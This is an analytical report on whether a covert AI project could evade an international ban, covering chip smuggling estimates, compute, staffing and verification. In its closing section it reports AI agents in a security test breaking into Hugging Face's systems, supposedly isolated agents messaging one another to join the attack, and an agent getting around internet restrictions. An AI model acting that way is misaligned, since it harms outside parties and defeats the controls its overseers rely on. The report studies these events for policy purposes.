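*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centers. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle count them at the factory. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict. Improvements in distributed training, which splits one training run between sites, make the size of any single building less informative. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material for similar reasons.

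Chip tracking is less developed than the comparison with nuclear inspections suggests. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to check that they stay there, or chips proving their own location. The first method needs governments to let inspectors in, and the second needs chips that are much harder to tamper with. Most of the methods they discuss would take years to develop. For now, American chip companies often do not know where their products end up.

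### Chips that crossed a border illegally

Export controls test how well outsiders can track chips that are being moved secretly. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Two American analysts then estimated that a determined smuggling effort would have an even chance of moving more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, although the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand.

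Two estimates now also cover 2025, one in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the other in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

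The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk used Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. It treated each chip in the 2024 figure as equal to an H100, although some were probably older and weaker. Epoch borrowed part of Grunewald and Fist's model, and all three depend heavily on the same press investigations. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases, since news of one American indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

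In that case, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. Epoch added up the chips in all the public allegations through 2025 and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of this total comes from the Supermicro case and from press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have imported more chips than its data centers contain. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

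The public allegations amount to a little under half of the smuggled compute if Epoch's median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if its upper figure is right. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute comes to light, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The share of smuggling that stays hidden is therefore largely an assumption of the model rather than a measurement.

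Detection also tends to come late. Epoch points out that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to stop. But by then the buyers may have been using the chips for a year or more.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't identify any smugglers.

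Searching for individual shipments, by contrast, can miss much of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to trace 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's AI compute. That would still be nearly half as much as Colossus 2 has, so a system that tracked 97% of the world's chips could miss a very large number. However, the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers, and press reports describe orders of a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

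Better enforcement might have caught more smugglers. Grunewald and Fist report that the American agency responsible had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Many smugglers succeeded against an understaffed, underfunded agency, so their record does not show what a well-funded inspectorate would miss.

### Evading a law without much stigma

The smuggling shows how visible chips are, but it is weak evidence of whether a norm constrains violators. The buyers were evading American law, and selling these chips is not illegal within China. Smugglers outside China had to fear prosecution, but their customers in China had little reason to be ashamed. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for the chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, and C4ADS found universities' purchases in the Chinese government's own procurement records. Chinese businessmen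 have also openly boasted online of obtaining hundreds of restricted chips, according to the news site Quartz.

This openness probably made the trade easier to study, since journalists could telephone the sellers and researchers could count the advertisements. Someone who broke a widely shared norm would have more to lose and would presumably advertise less, so detection rates from the chip trade may overstate how often violations that carry a real stigma would be detected. Buyers in an open market also don't need to restrict whom they hire or ask for technical help. A norm is supposed to weaken violators through those restrictions, so we can't estimate the size of that effect from the smuggling.

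Counting a whole country's compute is difficult even when most of it is legal. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), including about a million that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centers. A colleague got nearly the same number by estimating how much compute China's AI models need. This agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its estimate is within a factor of ten, and considers much greater accuracy very unlikely.

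### Research that needs only a few chips

Developing many new methods takes far less compute. Scher reports a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had taken less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or roughly 10²¹ calculations in total. Eight H100s running at their theoretical maximum would finish that many calculations in about 18 hours, though real experiments run more slowly.

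Colossus 2 has about 180,000 times as much compute as a cluster of eight H100-equivalents. With the same power use per H100-equivalent, the small cluster would draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car draws from a home charger. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size and calls them effectively undetectable.

The other half of the innovations needed more compute, and Barnett's count does not show which half contributed more to the models' performance. The result also comes from two 2024 models that are relatively easy to study, because Meta and DeepSeek had published a good deal about how they built them. If the unpublished innovations of companies that publish little came from larger experiments, these two models would make research seem to need less compute than it does.

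A method that works in a small experiment may also fail in a large one. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. To take an invented example, a new method might save 2% of the compute in a small test and 50% in a full training run. A researcher with eight chips could easily mistake the 2% for chance and abandon the idea. Another method might save 20% in the small test and nothing at full scale, and the same researcher would waste time on it. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google engineers, have also said that many promising ideas scale poorly and that finding the good ones takes larger experiments.

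The two findings are compatible, because Barnett measured what it took to develop an innovation and Gundlach and colleagues measured how its value changes with scale. A small, practically invisible group can come up with useful ideas, but it needs much more compute to find out which ones matter at the frontier. Nobody has publicly established how much more, and Scher notes that studies disagree about how much a lack of compute holds research back.

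### The people who can do the work

The supply of researchers is also limited, but estimates of its size are rough. Scher cites an earlier estimate, which he helped write, of the number of people relevant to frontier AI development. It ranges from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands reasonable.

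The range is wide because the definition is loose. Most software engineers could not design a better training method, but some people outside the leading companies surely could. For comparison, Smithson put the staff of the Soviet biological weapons program at about 65,000, so one covert program may have employed as many people as now work in this field worldwide, although her figure covers staff of every kind.

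The narrowest group is also the most concentrated, because by definition its members work for a few well-known companies. Outsiders can identify many of them from papers, conference talks and professional profiles. Outsiders can also learn something when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

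That inference would be weaker for AI today. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a company that doesn't publish its results. AI systems are also taking over part of the research, so the number of researchers may become a less reliable measure of how much work is going on.

### Trade secrets in AI companies

Leading AI companies keep a great deal secret and still make rapid progress. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report did not give the model's size, design or training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models without publishing their full methods. According to Epoch, the companies also often keep their deals to rent particular data centers secret.

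This objection to the idea that secrecy cripples research is reasonable, but a company with trade secrets is much more like a classified program than a covert one, since everyone knows that it exists and what it is trying to build. It can raise money by telling investors what it hopes to achieve. It can rent an enormous data center from Oracle or Amazon and tell local residents what the building is for. Its customers also report faults in its products, which is information the makers of a hidden weapon don't get.

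The companies also learn from each other despite their secrecy. California, where many of them are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so researchers can change jobs and take their tacit knowledge with them. Each company loses some of its advantage this way but gains from the people it hires. A covert program cannot easily recruit from its rivals or let its own staff leave to join them.

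A leak also does less damage to a company than to a secret project. If a competitor learns how OpenAI trained a model, OpenAI may lose some sales, but it does not have to close its data centers or deny that they exist. So it can share a secret with many employees and accept that some will talk. The rapid progress of these companies is good evidence that researchers can work well while keeping their methods from competitors, but much weaker evidence that they could work well in a project that had to hide its staff, suppliers and purpose.

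## Estimates of how far secrecy would hamper a covert AI project

Nobody has yet caught a government secretly developing frontier AI in breach of a norm, so researchers have no AI equivalent of the Soviet biological weapons program to study. They rely instead on expert judgment and detailed imagined scenarios. Most of them want governments to restrict AI, which gives them reason both to take covert projects seriously and to hope that a ban would work.

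### Is there a norm to break?

As of October 2026, no settled norm forbids developing dangerous AI capabilities, although more people are calling for one. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe this statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and draft a treaty along the same lines. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

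In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it.

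The companies' conduct is probably better evidence than their statements. States that break a strong norm usually deny it, whereas AI companies advertise what their models can do. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in the company's safety framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, so a norm may be forming about who should have such access. But there is little sign that developing such a model brings disgrace.

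### What a ban might achieve

In the most direct estimate of a ban's effect, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher expects that a treaty prohibiting certain AI research would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends heavily on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

The estimate assumes criminal law as well as stigma. Researchers could go to prison, and investors would withdraw to avoid legal and financial risk. Scher does not separate the effects of law and stigma, so we can't use his figure for a norm that works through stigma alone.

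It is also mainly an estimate of deterrence. If 95% of researchers obeyed the ban, total effort would fall to 5% of its previous level even if the violators remained as productive as before. Poor recruitment or isolation could reduce it further. The remaining effort could also come from many scattered academics or from one well-funded state project, and Scher expects the academics to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new approach.

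MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit the largest training runs and ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects among the main ways the treaty could fail, and say it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work. They think large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand how superintelligence could affect their power.

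Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about verification, although their working paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They propose six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology in or attached to the chips, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They say each could in principle verify compliance by itself. But they rate the effectiveness of the last three as unclear, and violators could evade the technical methods unless substantial further research improves them. The proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

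The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has explored covert projects in more detail. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends a course of action rather than predicting what will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to track chips and slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to develop military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report, in a podcast summary, that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the monitored ones.

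The scenario gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its project never won. This is a good reason to think China might try, but it does not make a covert project more likely to win.

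In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes the scenario for assuming away the political obstacles. He notes that its authors individually give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. A covert project that needed more than a decade would therefore have almost even odds of outlasting an effective agreement, and could then continue openly with a head start. Friedman also argues that each government would have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. If the declarations left out many chips, more than 1.5% of chips would be missing.

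### How quickly a small project could catch up

Secrecy would probably limit a project's compute more than anything else. But compute requirements fall as researchers find better algorithms, so a small project may eventually be able to do what once required a large one. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of calculations needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by a factor of three each year.

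Suppose that a covert project has a twentieth of the compute that the leading open project had when the ban began, and wants to reach the same capability. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

ln(20) / ln(g).

At the historical rate, the project would catch up in about 2.7 years. If requirements fell sixfold a year, it would need only 1.7.

The table also shows a project with 1/200 of the compute. This is closer to the covert project in *AI 2040*, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the rest of the world devotes about 100 million to AI research.

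| Yearly fall in compute required | Wait with 1/20 of the compute | Wait with 1/200 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 3-fold (historical trend) | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.4-fold | about 9 years | about 16 years |
| 1.1-fold | about 31 years | about 56 years |

The upper rows assume that algorithms keep improving about as fast as they do now, or faster. But the past trend came from thousands of people working openly with enormous amounts of compute, and a ban would aim to stop most of that work. If research effort fell to a tenth, the top of Scher's range, and progress slowed in proportion, the threefold yearly fall would become roughly 1.1-fold. Progress might slow less than that, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and those who remained could concentrate on the best ideas. If the speed of progress fell only with the square root of effort,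 the yearly fall would be about 1.4-fold.

How long a covert project takes therefore depends heavily on how much the norm slows everyone else's research. A project that can use other people's discoveries may need to wait only a few years, but one that must make most of them itself could need decades. The *AI 2040* estimate of more than a decade is plausible if the agreement slows research, but too optimistic if it doesn't.

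A small project might also gain less from each discovery, given the differences Gundlach and colleagues found between small and large training runs. If compute requirements fell only 1.7-fold a year at the covert project's scale, a project with a twentieth of the compute would need about 5.6 years to catch up.

On the other hand, a single discovery could bring several years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced compute requirements 7.2-fold. A similar breakthrough would shorten the 2.7-year wait to 11 months. Some participants in the online discussion of *AI 2040* fear a much larger breakthrough that would make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, in which case limited compute would hardly constrain a violator. Another participant doubts this, because most algorithmic progress so far seems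 to depend on scale.

Better algorithms would also weaken the treaty's limits. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to maintain the same control over capabilities. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They add that monitoring those computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as chips.

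Inspectors could keep a small project from expanding without finding it. Scher proposes that inspectors review training on all monitored chips for methods that nobody had disclosed before the ban. A covert team that found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips then couldn't use it in a large monitored data center without risking discovery.

In *AI 2040*, the monitored projects continue to improve, so a covert project that reached their 2030 level in 2040 would gain little. A participant in the discussion proposed dismantling the world's supply chain for advanced chips instead. A co-author of the scenario replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips could then provide a real advantage because nobody else would have moved ahead. A stricter ban can therefore slow a covert project but make its success more dangerous.

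The participant replied that governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would be extremely serious about the ban. He put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%, and thought other countries would then very likely bomb it. He also understood that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than a decade would have to keep replacing its equipment, and each purchase would risk discovery.

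### Finding enough people who won't talk

A covert AI project might need fewer people than a covert weapons program. If each person has an illustrative 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the project each year, the earlier leak formula gives a project with 500 staff only about a 1% chance of a leak over two years. Even at Grimes's highest leak rate, the two-year chance is about 22%. At the illustrative rate, the chance rises to 5% over ten years, so slowing a project down also makes it more likely to be discovered.

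Governments could encourage more people to talk. Scher recommends secure channels for whistleblowers, financial rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. He cites an American program for reporting financial crime that has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. If such measures made each of the 500 people ten times more likely to talk, the two-year chance of a leak would rise to nearly 10%. But Baker and colleagues point out that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A closed state could choose loyal people and watch them closely.

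The equipment might therefore expose the project first. A twentieth of the compute at Colossus 2 is about 74,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's Horinger site has, and that site's construction was visible from space. Even if analysts missed a secret site of that size, the project would stay secret only if construction workers, electricians and suppliers accepted a false explanation for the building.

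The norm may constrain a project more by limiting whom it can hire than by making its staff likely to leak. If 10,000 people worldwide could contribute to frontier AI, which is within Scher's range, and the same 1% to 10% of them remained willing to do forbidden research, there would be 100 to 1,000 candidates. They would be spread across several countries, and some would be untrustworthy or unwilling to work for the government in question. At the lower end, the project could not assemble a team of 500 experts.

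A government can also persuade or coerce people who would not volunteer, as the Soviet program did. An AI researcher might believe the work was defensive, especially if officials said a rival had a secret project too. No one has measured how strongly stigma would influence AI researchers under these conditions.

### What a covert project could still learn from others

Isolation would hurt a covert project's staff less if more research stayed public. Under a research ban, authorities might review papers before publication, and companies would have more reason to protect their methods. Scher suggests that outsiders might then know only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

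Participants in the *AI 2040* discussion disagreed about how much to publish. The scenario requires AI companies to publish their research so that others can check it, but publication would also help a covert project. One participant wanted to prevent researchers from sharing advances at all, and proposed placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it secretly. These two governments also have more resources than any other potential violator.

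Theft could replace some of the lost cooperation. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China may want to steal chips, algorithms, tacit knowledge about training, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Stolen weights would let a covert project use a finished model without repeating its training. They would save more effort than a stolen weapon design, because engineers would still have to learn how to build the weapon. But the project could not learn from the weights how to train a better model, so it would still need experts to make further progress.

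A covert project would find it harder to get help from suppliers. A company that buys faulty chips or has trouble connecting thousands of them can ask the manufacturer to send engineers. A violator would have to solve more of these problems alone or lie to the manufacturer.

The project would also lack customers' reports of faults. It could give its model to trusted officials or test it on tasks with checkable results, such as writing computer programs. This could be enough for a model that writes software, but it would reveal less about how the model behaves with different people in unfamiliar situations. Unlike money or staff, such varied use is difficult for a government to provide in secret.

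### Using AI without showing it

Secrecy restricts the use of AI much less than the use of biological weapons. Without leaving a data center, an AI system could analyse intelligence, look for weaknesses in computer systems or design other technologies for its owner, and outsiders would see only some of the results.

Commercial companies already have models they use internally or share with only a few customers. Lohn gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try when he testified in April 2026. He said leading models were beginning to provide a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. Mythos was not covert, since Anthropic had publicly announced it, but its value did not depend on everyone being able to use it.

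The participant who proposed dismantling the chip supply chain argued that a violator with advanced AI would probably still need to build robots, factories and drone armies before it could defeat its rivals, and that these would be conspicuous in a world with little advanced computing. He thought a covert project would be more dangerous under Plan A, because its AI could help its owner seize existing robots and computers.

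Success could also raise suspicion, as it does in Joseph and Malis's model. If a country suddenly began making scientific breakthroughs or launching cyberattacks that its known AI systems could not explain, other governments might suspect a hidden one. The country could avoid suspicion by using the system sparingly, but would then lose some of the benefit. The norm would restrict the most conspicuous uses while leaving many valuable ones available.

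### When AI systems do the research

The limits on staff will matter less if AI systems can do the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

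OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

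Neither company's figure measures how many researchers a project could do without. In an independent study from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and models have improved since, but they suggest that judging what to investigate and whether the answer is any good was harder to automate than programming.

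If automation eventually let 50 people do the work of 500, the chance of a leak over two years would fall from about 1% to 0.1%. The effect on recruitment might matter more, since 50 capable and loyal experts are much easier to find than 500. AI could also reduce the need for people to share tacit knowledge. Every copy of a model has the same skills, so a project could transfer those skills to another site without sending an experienced person to teach the staff.

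Automating AI research does not remove the need for compute and may increase it, because the AIs doing the research run on chips and so do their experiments. Scher concludes that a violator needs both experts and compute until AI can do most of the research, and only compute after that. He considers secret data centers the hardest challenge for verification, especially if governments agree to a ban only after AI has reached this stage.

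Automated researchers may be easier to control than human ones in declared facilities. Scher notes that inspectors could monitor all of their work with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people. But inspectors could not monitor AI systems on hidden chips, so the timing of a ban matters. If it began before AI could do most research, a violator would still need many people with scarce skills, whereas later it could start with a copied or stolen model that already had those skills.

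### Accidents that outsiders cannot investigate

A norm that drives AI development into hiding could make accidents harder to understand. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI said its own agents were probably responsible. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research then examined the incident, and both groups published reports in August.

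METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and other companies could read the reports and check whether their own agents might do the same.

A covert project could not call in METR or publish its records without revealing itself. If it compartmentalized information as the Soviet program did, its managers might not tell even their own safety staff everything. Investigators of an attack by hidden AI agents could be misled, as the doctors at Sverdlovsk were, and might also have to work while the attack was still under way.

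Agents that attack outside computers could expose a covert project, so the violator would have some reason to contain them. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the violator might contain its agents badly, and fear of exposure would also discourage it from warning anyone if they escaped. Public scrutiny doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI reported that another agent had got around its internet restrictions in September, after the investigators had published their findings.

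Whether a ban backfires by pushing AI development into secrecy depends on how much less likely a hidden project is to succeed and how much more dangerous its success would be. Suppose that open development would certainly produce superintelligence, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the figure Scher and colleagues use to argue for their treaty. If a ban replaced open development with a single covert project that had a 10% chance of success, the risk would be no higher than before, even if success always led to catastrophe. But if the covert project had a 30% chance of success, and success carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the ban would raise the total risk to 15%.

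The *AI 2040* estimate of less than 10% favours a ban in this comparison, but it covers only the chance that a covert project wins. A project that gave its owner no decisive advantage could still cause a serious accident. The comparison also leaves out what happens if the agreement breaks down. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Even a false suspicion could then restart the race, because a government with no secret project would struggle to prove it to its rivals.
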